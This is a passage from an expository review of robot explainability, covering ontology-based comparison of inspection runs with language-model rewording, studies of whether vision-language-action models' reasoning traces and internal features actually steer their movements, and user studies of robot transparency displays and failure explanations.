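The narrowest range is 40 to 46 seconds, so the 60-second run has an atypical duration. A run is typical only if all its measures are, so this run is atypical even if its cost and number of tasks are typical.

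An unusual run may still be a good one. The person may have spent extra time looking closely at a scratch, in which case the 60-second run might have been the best inspection of the ten. An exceptionally fast run can also fall outside the range. If the classifier missed the same kind of scratch in every run, its mistakes would not make any run unusual.

The chosen share largely decides how many runs the system flags. With the same ten durations, the results are:

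| Share | Runs the range must hold | Typical range in seconds | Runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 40 to 44 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 40 to 46 | 3 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 40 to 60 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 40 to 75 | 1 |

At a share of 0.8, the 60-second run becomes typical. At 0.5, the ranges 40 to 44, 41 to 45 and 42 to 46 are equally narrow. The program keeps the first one it finds, so it flags a 45-second run for no good reason. The program can also flag runs when nothing remarkable has happened. If all ten runs had taken slightly different times between 40 and 41 seconds, a share of 0.7 would still leave three outside the range.

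Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used this method because setting limits by hand would require knowing the usual values in advance. But someone still has to choose what share of the runs each range must hold. They chose 0.68 because about 68% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average. This statistical convention is unrelated to how many inspections deserve a second look. With 18 runs, each range had to hold at least 13, so at most five could be outside it. If the same five were outside on every measure, 13 runs would be typical, but if a different five were outside on each measure, only three runs would be typical.

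A run's label can also change after the run ends. If the next three runs in the example took 58, 59 and 61 seconds, the range at a share of 0.7 would have to hold ten of the 13 runs. It would stretch from 40 to 60 seconds, and the 60-second run would change from atypical to typical. An operator who reads that a run was atypical therefore needs to know which runs the system compared it with.

### Retrieving the differences

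To explain how two runs differed, the system uses ACXON, an algorithm from the 2025 work on drinks. ACXON starts from the two runs and follows the links between stored facts. The operator, or a program acting for them, chooses how far it goes:

| Level of detail | Facts it adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct relations between the runs | Run X is faster than run Y |
| 2 | Things linked to each run, and how they compare | Run X is typical, run Y is atypical |
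| 3 | Facts about those things | Run X's cost is 0, run Y's cost is 3 |

ACXON then removes whatever the runs have in common. For example, if both runs were atypical, the narrative would not mention that. ACXON groups the remaining facts by topic and joins them with words such as "and", "which" and "while", so that a sentence can give a fact about one run and then the matching fact about the other.

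Leaving out shared facts makes the answer contrastive, but it can also hide a problem that affected both runs. If the camera lens was dirty during both runs, and the memory recorded this each time, the comparison would omit it. To reveal the problem, the operator would have to compare one of them with a run from before the lens got dirty.

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues tested ACXON on 30 pairs of plans for problems from international planning competitions. They compared it with the method from the tray-filling work, which they ran once for each plan. At the highest level of detail, ACXON cut the average number of facts from 306 to 91 and the time to hear them from about 13 minutes to just over four, which is still far too long for a conversation beside a robot. At the lowest level, ACXON's explanations took about nine seconds to hear instead of five, because they compared the plans, while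 the old method's only identified each one as a plan.

The researchers also proposed limiting ACXON to the kinds of facts the user asks for. When they limited the drinks example to qualities such as cost, the retrieved facts fell from 15 to seven. A person can inspect and change a restriction like this, but it is much harder to know what a language model will leave out.

### Rewording the narrative

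The 2026 system prompts a language model to shorten ACXON's narrative and simplify its language while keeping the meaning. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues used gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model small enough to run on one graphics card in the laboratory. Producing an explanation, including building the narrative, took roughly 10 to 20 seconds.

The narrative of runs X and Y shows why the researchers wanted to reword it. One sentence gives Plan X's makespan (their term for duration) only as "Plan X makespan", and the value appears in a later sentence. The language model's version gives all three figures for each run and adds that X is typical and Y atypical.

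The researchers compared every run with every other, which gave 18 × 17 ÷ 2 = 153 pairs. For each pair, they generated a narrative at all three levels of detail and had the model reword it. The averages were:

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in the ontology-only narrative | 28 | 742 | 1,789 |
| Words after rewording | 19 | 105 | 132 |
| Reading ease of the narrative | 87.0 | 67.6 | 48.2 |
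| Reading ease after rewording | 86.3 | 80.7 | 84.6 |
| Similarity between the two texts | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

Rewording shortened the text by 93% at the highest level of detail, so hearing it at a slow speaking pace would take less than a minute instead of about 12. It also made the texts easier to read at levels 2 and 3, but the small difference at level 1 was not statistically significant.

Each run appears in 17 of the 153 comparisons, so the comparisons are not independent, but the statistical tests seem to treat them as independent. This probably doesn't matter much for the reductions in length at levels 2 and 3, because they are so large. But all the data come from one person and 18 runs, so they provide little evidence about other people or jobs.

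The researchers then tested requests for a shorter explanation. At level 3, the average length fell from 121 words to 61, and the similarity fell from 0.79 to 0.71. Reading ease did not change significantly. The starting texts averaged 121 words in this test and 132 in the main one, presumably because the model did not always word the same narratives identically. Two operators who ask the same question may therefore get somewhat different answers.

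### What the scores measure

The reading score, called Flesch Reading Ease, depends only on the length of sentences and words:

```
reading ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences)
                       − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)
```

A false sentence scores as well as a true one of the same length, and so does a sentence with its words in random order.

The similarity score sounds closer to a test of meaning, but it compares how often each word occurs in the two texts, ignoring very common words such as "and". If *a* and *b* are the counts of a word in the two texts, the score is:

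```
similarity = Σ(a × b) ÷ (√Σa² × √Σb²)
```

The sums run over all the words counted. "Run X is cheaper than run Y" and "Run Y is cheaper than run X" contain the same words, so they score the maximum of 1 even though they contradict each other. "Run X costs less" would score lower than the reversed sentence, although it is correct. A score of 0.79 shows that the texts share much of their vocabulary but doesn't show whether the facts were preserved.

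None of these measures tests whether people understood the explanations. A person might read a clear 132-word paragraph and still be unable to say why run Y took longer. Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations*, a short conference version of the work, that a complete evaluation may need dedicated user studies.

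In *When to explain* (Love, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), eight older adults interacted with a robot that fetched objects and explained its failures. They generally wanted short, direct explanations, but when something had failed they also wanted more detail that they could act on. Their preferences shifted with the situation, and the findings are preliminary because the sample was so small. Still, they suggest that the inspection system's labels could prompt the robot to describe a typical run in one sentence and offer more detail about an atypical one.

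### What the ontology guarantees and what the model can distort

Every statement in an ontology-only narrative comes from the robot's memory, and the program adds little more than connecting words. If the memory contains a cost of 0 doubts for run X and 3 for run Y, and the rules are correct, the narrative will report that run X was "cheaper". It can't contain an invented reason for the difference. Each term also keeps the same meaning throughout, so "cheaper" always means fewer doubts.

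The ontology can't guarantee that the stored values are right. If the recording missed one of the robot's doubts, the narrative would use consistent terms but still repeat the wrong cost. The ontology also can't guarantee that the facts include what matters, as the missing threshold and the uncounted defects show.

The language model can introduce errors after the system retrieves the facts from memory. Omission is the most likely error, because a narrative of nearly 1,800 words can't keep all its content when cut to 132. In the paper's example, the model's first version reports that run X is typical and run Y atypical. When asked for a shorter version, the model still describes X as typical but drops the label for Y. A reader might guess the label from the contrast, but could also assume that the system had not classified Y. The missing label was probably the most useful one in the text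 for an operator who asked what was different about run Y.

A model could also swap the runs, miscopy a number or add a cause. The example narrative gives only the two durations and the number of doubts, so "Run Y took longer because the robot was unsure three times" would add a causal link, though it sounds reasonable and may be true. Adding a few words such as "because" would barely affect the similarity score.

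Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues looked through the explanations for major surprises. A few contained bullet points, and one was very hard to read. The model had turned its original narrative of 4,876 words into 941 words that listed almost every difference. The reading score fell from −18 to −147, while the next-worst explanation scored 56. The researchers recommend that users of the method inspect the explanations for their own task and adjust the instructions to the model. They reported problems with format and length but gave no count of factual errors, which are easy to miss when reading 459 similar texts.

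The design makes such errors easier to catch than in a system where a language model composes the whole answer itself, because the complete narrative exists before the model rewords it. A program could check that each number in the new text belongs to the right run. The screen could also show the original facts behind any sentence the operator selects, so the operator could use the short version without having to trust it completely.

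### What an operator can change

When an operator asks for a shorter or clearer explanation, only the text changes, not the stored facts or how the robot inspects the next case. If the operator corrected a wrong cost in the memory and the system ran its rules again, the comparisons would change, and the typical range might too. But these rules describe completed runs. The correction would not change the image classifier or the confidence threshold, which determine when the robot leaves a case for the person.

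In the drinks example, by contrast, the robot compares its plans before it moves. The explanation contains the same facts that make tea the better choice, so correcting the location of the cola could change which drink the robot fetches. Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues also point out that the person may simply prefer the plan the robot ranked lower, and an explanation gives them a chance to choose it.

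The researchers hope that future versions of the inspection robot will use explanations to assess and improve their own work. At present, a person decides whether a case the robot doubts is good or defective, but the researchers describe no way to use that decision to retrain the classifier. If a harmless reflection makes the robot doubt a case, it may doubt the next similar case too. The explanation would show the operator how many cases the robot doubted, but the operator would have to go back to the images recorded during the run to find the reflection.

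## Robots driven by neural networks that write out their reasoning

The inspection robot's operator could read how often its image classifier was uncertain but could not correct the classifier. In a robot driven by a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network also chooses the movements, so far more of the robot's behaviour depends on something people can't read or edit directly. Some newer VLAs write a reasoning trace, a short text about the scene and the next step, before they act. People can read this trace and, in some systems, rewrite it. In experiments since 2024, rewriting it has sometimes changed what the robot did and sometimes made almost no difference.

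### From camera image to movement

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is built around a network already trained on images and text from the internet. The VLA breaks the camera image and the written instruction into pieces called tokens and represents each token as a list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer of the network recalculates these numbers, taking the other tokens into account, and the final stage turns them into a movement.

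VLAs differ in how they do this last step. Some, such as OpenVLA, output movements in the same way that a language model outputs words. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, explain that developers take rarely used tokens from the vocabulary and make them stand for movements. Others, such as π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, have a second network, the action expert, which starts from random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a movement. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, give the formula for training it. The program mixes a recorded movement with random noise:

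mixture = (1 − t) × noise + t × recorded movement

Here *t* is a number between 0 and 1. The network takes the mixture, the image and the instruction, and learns to predict the recorded movement minus the noise. This difference is the direction in which to adjust the numbers.

Both designs output a list of numbers. For a robot arm, each step typically has seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to rotate it and one to open or close the gripper.

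A VLA has no entry like the household robot's "fetch cup" action. It is trained only to produce movements that resemble those in recorded demonstrations, and this training doesn't require it to store what must be true before a movement or what the movement will change. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a trained policy that reliably put a tin of soup into a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the soup ended up on the floor. The policy had no stored basket location that a person looking for the fault could check.

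### How DeepThinkVLA learned to write traces

DeepThinkVLA writes a new trace before each group of ten movement steps. When its task is to turn on a stove, for example, the trace describes where the stove and its knob are, adds that the arm is nearby and ends with the next step, turning the knob. Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepThinkVLA*, express the two stages as a product of probabilities:

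P(trace, movements | image, instruction) = P(trace | image, instruction) × P(movements | image, instruction, trace)

A readable trace may not explain the robot's movements, because the last term also includes the image and the instruction as direct inputs to them. The movements could therefore depend on the trace heavily, slightly or not at all.

DeepThinkVLA learned its first reasoning traces from other models. Yin and colleagues picked out the moments in recorded demonstrations when the gripper opened or closed. A large vision-language model wrote a trace for each of these moments, and a smaller model, trained on those traces, wrote the rest. DeepThinkVLA then learned to imitate both the traces and the movements. At this stage its traces resembled MIRIAM's explanations, which came from an expert who watched videos of the vehicles.

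In the second stage, DeepThinkVLA practised in simulation and received a reward after each attempt:

reward = a × (1 if the task succeeded) + b × (1 if the trace had the right format)

The constants *a* and *b* set how much each part of the reward counts. The reward does not depend on whether the trace is true. The training method compares each attempt with others at the same task and gives every word and movement in an attempt the same credit. A false sentence in a successful attempt therefore becomes more likely, along with the movements that worked.

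Yin and colleagues wanted to know whether the trace helped the robot to adapt, so they changed the simulation's dynamics, which govern how commands turn into motion, and measured how far success fell:

| Policy | Fall in success (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| π0-FAST, which writes no trace | 31.6 |
| DeepThinkVLA after imitation only | 32.0 |
| DeepThinkVLA after practice in simulation | 24.4 |
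| The same policy with its trace hidden | 27.7 |

After imitation alone, the reasoning trace did not help. Practice reduced the fall by 7.6 points, and 4.3 points of that improvement remained when the researchers hid the trace. The trace had begun to help, but more than half of the improvement did not depend on it.

### Supplying the right trace with the wrong instruction

Before DeepThinkVLA, *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Zawalski, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed that people could correct a robot through its trace. The policy in that study succeeded in only 32% of attempts at its hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a cup. Success rose to 80% when a person gave feedback in ordinary language, ChatGPT rewrote the trace to match, and the policy used the new text for its next five steps.

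Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, measured how much control the trace has over DeepThinkVLA by making it disagree with the instruction. They used ten simulated tasks from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark for robot arms. All ten take place on the same tabletop, so the camera image alone can't settle which one the robot should do. A program made the instructions wrong by swapping the names of objects. "Turn on the stove", for instance, became "turn on the cream cheese box". Each condition covered 600 episodes:

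| Instruction | Trace | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Written from the right instruction | 97.3% |
| Wrong | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Written from the right instruction | 59.3% |

For the last condition, the researchers ran the policy twice each time it was due to write a trace. They gave the first run the right instruction, kept its trace and discarded its movements. They gave the second run the wrong instruction and the first run's trace, and the robot carried out the second run's movements. The right instruction could therefore affect the robot only through the trace.

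Supplying the correct trace recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 percentage points lost to the wrong instruction. All ten tasks improved, by between 10.0 and 86.7 points. If the trace had no effect and each task was equally likely to get better or worse, the chance of all ten improving would be 1 in 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. So on these tasks the trace helps to determine what the robot does. Wrong text in a trace also affects the robot's behaviour, so there should be limits on who can edit the trace.

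Trinh and colleagues had predicted that a correct trace would bring success to within 5 to 15 points of the clean runs, but the actual gap was 38.0 points. The policy still received the wrong instruction when generating movements, which may explain much of the gap, but the conflict between the instruction and the trace could have disrupted the policy in some other way. Inserting the trace also duplicated its start and end markers, and the researchers did not measure how this affected success. They did not test an empty trace either, which would have separated the benefit of adding the right text from that of removing the wrong text.

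An operator would rarely face this exact situation, because someone who noticed a wrong instruction would correct it. Checking the traces by hand would also be difficult, because the policy can write 30 of them in an episode, which lasts up to 300 steps. In the experiment, a program replaced every trace.

### Corrections that changed only the text

An operator is more likely to find that the instruction is right and the trace is wrong. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, studied this case with a program that corrects traces as the policy writes them. A separate model looks at the camera image and the unfinished trace and estimates the probability that the finished trace will be correct. If the estimate is too low, the program takes the policy's ten likeliest next tokens and adjusts their probabilities:

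new probability ∝ old probability × exp(β × (score − average score))

A token scores higher if choosing it makes a correct trace more likely, and β sets the strength of the correction. For DeepThinkVLA, β was 10, so if a token scored 0.1 above the average, the correction multiplied its probability relative to that of a token with an average score by about 2.7.

The corrections made DeepThinkVLA's traces much more accurate. Claims about whether the gripper was holding something went from 69.3% correct to 90.2%, and claims about what to do next from 68.8% to 85.9%, as judged by another AI model. Yet the robot's success rate hardly changed over 1,509 simulated episodes. In one example, the trace described the robot as holding a box of cream cheese that it had not yet picked up. Correcting this made little difference to the movements.

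The same method did improve Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model from NVIDIA. In one scene the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the trace referred to the green light for traffic going straight and included a plan to accelerate. When the researchers substituted a trace that identified the arrow and included a plan to stop, the planned path changed and the car slowed down. In the 300 of 888 simulated drives where the uncorrected car had strayed furthest from the reference path, the corrections reduced the collision rate by 30.4%. However, each decision took about 2.3 seconds on a powerful processor, and a car at 30 mph travels roughly 30 metres in that time.

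The two results for DeepThinkVLA are compatible. In Trinh and colleagues' experiment, the trace was the only input that named the right object. In Karnik and colleagues', the instruction already named it, and the camera images probably showed whether the gripper was empty. Karnik and colleagues also cite tests in which DeepThinkVLA's movements depended on the object names in the trace but not on spatial terms or the order of the steps. An operator who corrects an object's name therefore has a fair chance of changing what the robot does, but correcting a claim about the robot's grip will probably change only the text.

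This insensitivity helps while the traces are so unreliable, because a robot that acted on every false claim that it was holding something would often carry an empty gripper to the bowl. False claims are probably less common in ordinary use, since Karnik and colleagues kept only scenes for which the policy had written contradictory traces. Still, an operator who relied on the trace to tell whether the robot had picked something up would sometimes be misled.

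A robot can also write a correct plan and then fail to carry it out. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a policy whose written plans were 100% accurate on familiar tasks, and found that most of its failures came from movements that did not follow the plan. For example, the plan was to pick up the soup, but the arm grasped the cream cheese. Their remedy is to generate several candidate movements, simulate the outcome of each and have a vision-language model choose the one that best matches the plan. This raised success by 8% on familiar tasks. The simulator explicitly predicts the result of each movement, which the policy does not do, but someone has to build a simulator that matches the robot's surroundings.

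### Better driving without better reasons

Karnik and colleagues improved a driving model by improving its traces, but driving can also improve when the traces do not. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an Alpamayo model on 200 driving scenes. One had learned by imitation, and the other had been trained further with rewards for good driving. An annotator judged whether the two versions' traces differed substantially and whether each fitted the scene. The researchers then checked which version's planned path was closer to the recorded demonstration.

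The further training often improved the path even when the trace stayed much the same or got worse. The car's sideways position improved most reliably when the trace improved too, but it also improved in some scenes where neither trace fitted what the camera showed. Foutter and colleagues call the link between better traces and better paths inconclusive. The study is small, especially once the 200 scenes are divided into categories, but it is enough to show that better driving is not good evidence of better explanations.

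They then devised a test of whether a trace is consistent. It divides the trace into a description of the scene, a justification and a decision, and makes five checks:

| Compared | Question |
|---|---|
| Image and description | Does the description fit what the camera shows? |
| Description and justification | Does the justification follow from the description? |
| Justification and decision | Does the decision follow from the justification? |
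| Decision and path | Does the planned path carry out the decision? |
| Justification and path | Does the planned path fit the justification? |

Each check, *R*, scores 1 for consistent and 0 for inconsistent, and the result is their product:

F = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

If any of the five checks scores 0, *F* is therefore 0. Suppose a fallen tree blocks the lane. The trace describes the tree and a clear lane to the left, gives the blocked lane as a reason to go around, and ends with a decision to change lanes. If the planned path moves left, all five checks score 1. If it goes straight on, the last two checks score 0, so *F* is 0.

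If the checks are accurate, a faithful trace should always pass, so a failure is evidence against faithfulness. But an unfaithful trace can pass too. The part of the network that plans the path receives the image directly, so the car might have moved left only because the vehicle in front did. The network could still have written the same sensible trace about the tree, and every check would score 1.

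To rule this out, someone has to change the trace and see whether the path changes with it. Under Foutter and colleagues' strict definition of faithfulness, replacing "keep lane" with "turn right" must make the car plan a right turn, even if it would have stayed in its lane based on the image alone. DeepThinkVLA does not meet this definition, because a wrong instruction still affected its movements when the trace was right. Foutter and colleagues consider such interventions impractical as a training goal, so they use the consistency test instead.

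They trained a model called Pinocchio to make the five checks, and used its scores as part of the reward for a driving model of their own. On about 20,000 scenes from Germany, 61.4% of the driving model's outputs were consistent overall, compared with 43.4% for a version rewarded for path accuracy but not consistency. The path error of the model rewarded for consistency was about 4% larger. Its improvement in consistency may partly come from fitting Gemini's particular judgments, because Google's Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and judged the final results. On 100 traces, Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators 87% to 95% of the time, depending on the question.

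Foutter and colleagues also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 of the German scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. Both scores are very low, and the difference, about five scenes against three, is weak evidence that either model is better. In one scene, Alpamayo generated a trace in which the car would yield to a cyclist, but its planned path had the car steer without slowing down.

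### Finding and adjusting features inside the network

Other researchers bypass the trace and examine the network's activations. Häon and colleagues looked at a step in each layer whose output is a weighted sum:

output = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

Each *w* is a fixed list of numbers the network learned in training, and each *a* is an activation that depends on the current image and instruction. The researchers worked out which words each *w* makes more likely and found some *w*s related to ideas such as "slow", "fast" or "up". They then held the matching activations at a chosen value while the policy ran.

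In simulation, the "fast" groups made the robot's hand move 27.73% further on average than the "slow" groups. The researchers also ran each setting ten times on a real arm. Turning up "low" produced the lowest paths, but "high" looked much like the unmodified policy. In the speed test, "slow" made the movements smaller and "fast" made little difference. For that test, the arm carried out only the unmodified movements, and the program calculated what the others would have been.

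Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, start from a feature that a person has chosen, such as how the robot grasps a mug. From labelled examples, they fit a formula that estimates the feature from a layer's activations, *x*:

estimate = W · x + b

If the estimate is outside the desired range, the program adds the smallest change that brings it to the nearest limit:

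change = (limit − estimate) × W ÷ ‖W‖²

Suppose a layer had only two activations, x = (1, 1), and that W = (3, 4) and b = 0. The estimate would be 7. To bring it down to 2, the program would add (2 − 7) × (3, 4) ÷ 25 = (−0.6, −0.8) to the activations. This would change them to (0.4, 0.2), which give an estimate of 2.

They tested this on π0.5 with two grasping tasks. One used a real mug full of coffee, where grasping the rim would put one of the robot's fingers in the drink. The other used a simulated wine bottle, which is more stable when held by the base.

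| How often the robot used the preferred grasp | Mug | Wine bottle |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified policy | 14% | 28% |
| Reworded instruction | 46% | 40% |
| Häon and colleagues' method | 38% | 3% |
| Buurmeijer and colleagues' method | 74% | 73% |

This is a much more precise correction than retraining the network, and it added only about 1% to the computing time. But the robot still put a finger in the coffee in about a quarter of the runs. The formula guarantees only that the estimate will be in the desired range, so the robot may still not behave as intended, and Buurmeijer and colleagues do not claim that the method guarantees safety.

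### What the studies of activations disagree on

In the wine bottle test, Häon and colleagues' method made the preferred grasp less common, so activations that seem to match an idea may not control the behaviour people associate with it. Grant and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by switching off individual features in five VLAs. Depending on the model, this had no effect in 28% to 92% of the feature-task pairs they tried, probably because each network spreads the same information over several features.

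They also recorded a policy's activations during one task and inserted them when the policy was given a different scene and instruction. π0.5 followed the path from the first task 99.6% of the time. If the activations represented something like "pick up the cup", the robot should have gone to wherever the cup now was. On a real arm, the researchers recorded the activations, moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres, and then inserted the recorded activations. The arm closed its gripper at the old position in all 50 trials.

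Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy replays movements to fixed coordinates, and that this explains failures like the one with the soup. The evidence for this general conclusion is mixed. They inserted the activations near the end of the action expert, where the network may already have worked out most of the movement. Without the insertion, the arm did go to the object's new position. The result also varied between models and was only 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5.

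The studies also give different impressions of how much the instruction matters. Grant and colleagues found that most of the models relied mainly on the image whenever the scene made the goal clear. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a simple program could identify the type of instruction from each model's activations with more than 99% accuracy. Information can therefore be readable inside a network without affecting what the robot does.

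Wulff and Cangelosi found that reversing direction words such as "left" and "right" strongly changed the movements predicted by π0.5 and a newer version of GR00T, while naming an object that wasn't there had much less effect. They see their results as complementary to Grant and colleagues', because they measured changes in the predicted movement at single moments in recorded demonstrations, not whether a robot completed its task. A change of wording can alter a movement without making the task fail.

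They compared two ways of testing whether a layer matters. The direct way is to replace the layer's activations and run the network again, but doing this for every layer is slow, so researchers often use a quicker calculation that estimates the result. For GR00T, the estimates closely matched the direct tests, with a correlation of 0.946, where 1 is perfect agreement. For π0.5, the correlation was only 0.089, so an engineer who trusted the quick method could easily blame the wrong layer.

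None of these methods recovers a list of preconditions and effects. An engineer with access to the network can look for a feature that someone has already thought of, and may be able to adjust it, but an operator standing beside the robot has no practical way to do either.

### Checking results against explicit facts

Developers can also check what the network does against explicit facts, without changing the network. For example, if a trace describes the robot as holding the cream cheese, a rule could require the gripper's fingers to be closed around something. Developers would then be able to detect a false claim from the sensor reading without having to understand the network. In simulation, Karnik and colleagues similarly compared the gap between the fingers before and after a trace that called for a grasp or a release.

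Wang and colleagues' ontology is a fuller version of this idea. It keeps an entry for each fact that a task requires but the robot has not achieved. In August 2026, Wang and colleagues also reported using it alongside a learned repair program. They took 2,000 stretches of recorded demonstrations, each 25 steps long, and replayed the movements in a simulator. Of these, 261 failed the simulator's own test of whether the task's conditions had been met. For each failure, a neural network proposed new positions for objects or joints. After these changes, 142 of the 261 passed the test.

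In this experiment, the same network proposed the changes every time, so the ontology's record of each failure did not determine the repair. Wang and colleagues also used overlapping sets of demonstrations to prepare and test the network, so the results don't show how well it would perform on new demonstrations.

The main limit is that the program wrote the new positions directly into the simulator, so a misplaced plate reappeared somewhere else without the robot touching it. In a separate illustration, a simulated arm did carry out a repair. It put a mug down beside a desk organiser, failed the check, and passed after trying a different position. That was a single selected example, and it used a conventional controller. A robot in a real kitchen would still need to find a movement that gets the plate to the right place.

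## Understanding and trust in experiments with people

Wang and colleagues' ontology can identify the fact that made a robot's task fail, but a person still has to understand that fact and decide how far to rely on the robot. Researchers have mostly studied understanding and reliance in separate experiments. People understood robots better when they could see a robot's plan or read why an action had failed. But explanations that gave people no good reason to follow a robot also made them more willing to follow it.

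### The R5 robot and its six drives

Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tested whether seeing a robot's plan helps people with no training to understand it. Their robot, R5, is a small, cheap tracked machine at the University of Bath that searches a space for people. Its plan has six drives, each of which combines a goal with the conditions for pursuing it:

| Drive, highest priority first | When it takes effect | What the robot does |
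|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Near an obstacle, once enough time has passed | Shuts down for a fixed time to save its battery |
| Protect Motors | The motors draw too much current | Stops, signals for help and waits |
| Moving So Look | The robot is moving without scanning ahead | Starts scanning |
| Detect Human | The robot senses heat that could come from a person | Moves and flashes lights to make the person move, which confirms the detection |
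| Emergency Avoid | Infrared sensors detect a nearby obstacle | Reverses a little and turns towards the clearer side |
| Roam | Whenever the robot is not asleep | Explores and steers around obstacles |

A drive can interrupt any drive with a lower priority. If R5 is roaming and comes too close to a bucket, Emergency Avoid takes over until the robot has backed away, and then roaming resumes. Sleep is a special case because its priority starts very low and rises until the robot has slept.

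The display showed the drives as labelled boxes and highlighted each one as it became active. The information came from the robot's planner, which transmitted every step by radio as it ran. The display therefore accurately reflected the process that chose the robot's actions, but it left out the lower levels of the plan and did not let viewers change anything.

In the first study, 45 people watched a five-minute video of R5 in a pen with a researcher, and about half of them saw the display alongside it. The participants then described in their own words what the robot's task was, why its lights flashed and what the person was doing. A researcher who did not know which video each participant had seen scored each answer out of two.

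In the second study, 55 adult visitors to a science centre in Bristol watched the real robot for at least three minutes. The researchers switched the display on for some periods and off for others.

| | Video only | Video and display | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22 | 23 | 28 | 27 |
| Accuracy out of 6 | 1.86 | 3.39 | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective | 68% | 74% | 50% | 89% |
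| Said the robot was thinking | 36% | 65% | 46% | 56% |

The display raised accuracy by nearly a standard deviation in both studies, and both results were statistically significant. The second study was less well controlled. Visitors who saw the display were eight years younger on average than those who didn't, and more of them had science or engineering degrees. The second study also scored a fourth question, about why the robot sometimes stopped with its lights off, although Wortham and colleagues still report the total out of 6. But the first study, whose groups were matched beforehand, found almost the same improvement.

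### What viewers of the display still got wrong

Among people who saw only the video, 68% said they understood the robot's objective, but the group earned less than a third of the available points. The display greatly improved accuracy in that study but hardly changed how many people said they understood. People's ratings of their own understanding, which the MIRIAM study relied on, are therefore a poor substitute for testing it.

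The test was fairly easy for anyone who could read the display, because the label "Detect Human" more or less reveals the robot's task and why its lights were flashing. A harder test would have asked people to predict what R5 would do next if, for example, it sensed heat while its motors were straining.

Even with the display, some people misunderstood the robot badly. One viewer with a science or engineering degree thought R5 might be making a three-dimensional map and was about to throw something into a bucket. The display highlighted Sleep whenever the robot shut down, but only one of the 23 people who saw it in the video study recognised this. In a preliminary report, *What Does the Robot Think?* (2016), Wortham and colleagues suggested that non-specialists might do better with sentences generated from arguments, the approach the Aberdeen group took with its drone.

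The researchers had expected the display to make people less likely to describe R5 in human terms. But in the video study, more of the people who saw the display said the robot was thinking, though this difference was barely significant and the one in the second study was not significant. Wortham and colleagues suggest that people assume moving around a room is easy and are surprised by how many steps it takes. Ratings of the robot's intelligence hardly changed. Neither study measured trust, so we can't tell whether the people who understood R5 better would have relied on it more sensibly.

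### Which explanations help people fix a failure

Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, asked untrained people to work out why a robot had stopped and how to get it going again, whereas R5's viewers only had to describe what they saw. In the simulation, a wheeled, one-armed Fetch robot had to move an object such as a milk carton from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail for six reasons, including that the object was missing, hidden, too far away or too close to other objects. Each failure had one remedy, which the robot could not carry out itself.

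The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded ten who diagnosed every failure correctly without help, since they were probably not novices. The other 70 each saw six failures with no explanation, followed by twelve more in one of these conditions:

| Condition | What people read when the robot could not find a hidden object |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object |
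| Failed action and context | It could not find the object because the object is hidden |
| Failed action and history | It finished scanning but could not find the object |
| All three | It finished scanning but could not find the object because the object is hidden |

For each person, the researchers calculated how much diagnosis improved between the first six failures and the last twelve. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed causes and false alarms:

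F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If someone answers "hidden" four times and is right three times, their precision for that cause is 3/4. If the object was hidden in five cases, their recall is 3/5, and their F1 score is about 0.67.

People who read about the context improved significantly more at finding the cause than people who read only about actions (p = 0.014) or read nothing (p = 0.001). Explanations with history also helped more than no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over explanations without history. The evidence on remedies was weaker because the overall tests were not significant, though context and history each helped more than no explanation.

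The results on causes are not very surprising, because an explanation with context includes the cause. Choosing the remedy is a better test of understanding, since people had to work it out from the explanation. Still, many robots stop without giving any reason, and when an explanation includes only the failed action, a person still has to guess why it failed. For the household robot, an explanation with context would be "I reached the shelf but could not find the cup, because the cup is not there." With that, someone could put a cup on the shelf, but to prevent the same failure tomorrow, they would also need to find and correct the stored location.

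Das and colleagues wrote the first set of explanations by hand, knowing the true cause of each failure. They then trained a neural network to write them from the robot's state, including its distance from the object and which action had failed. On average, the networks gave the right explanation for 82% of failures in an office that was not in the training data. They often confused "too far away" with "too close to other objects", which would lead a person to fix the wrong thing.

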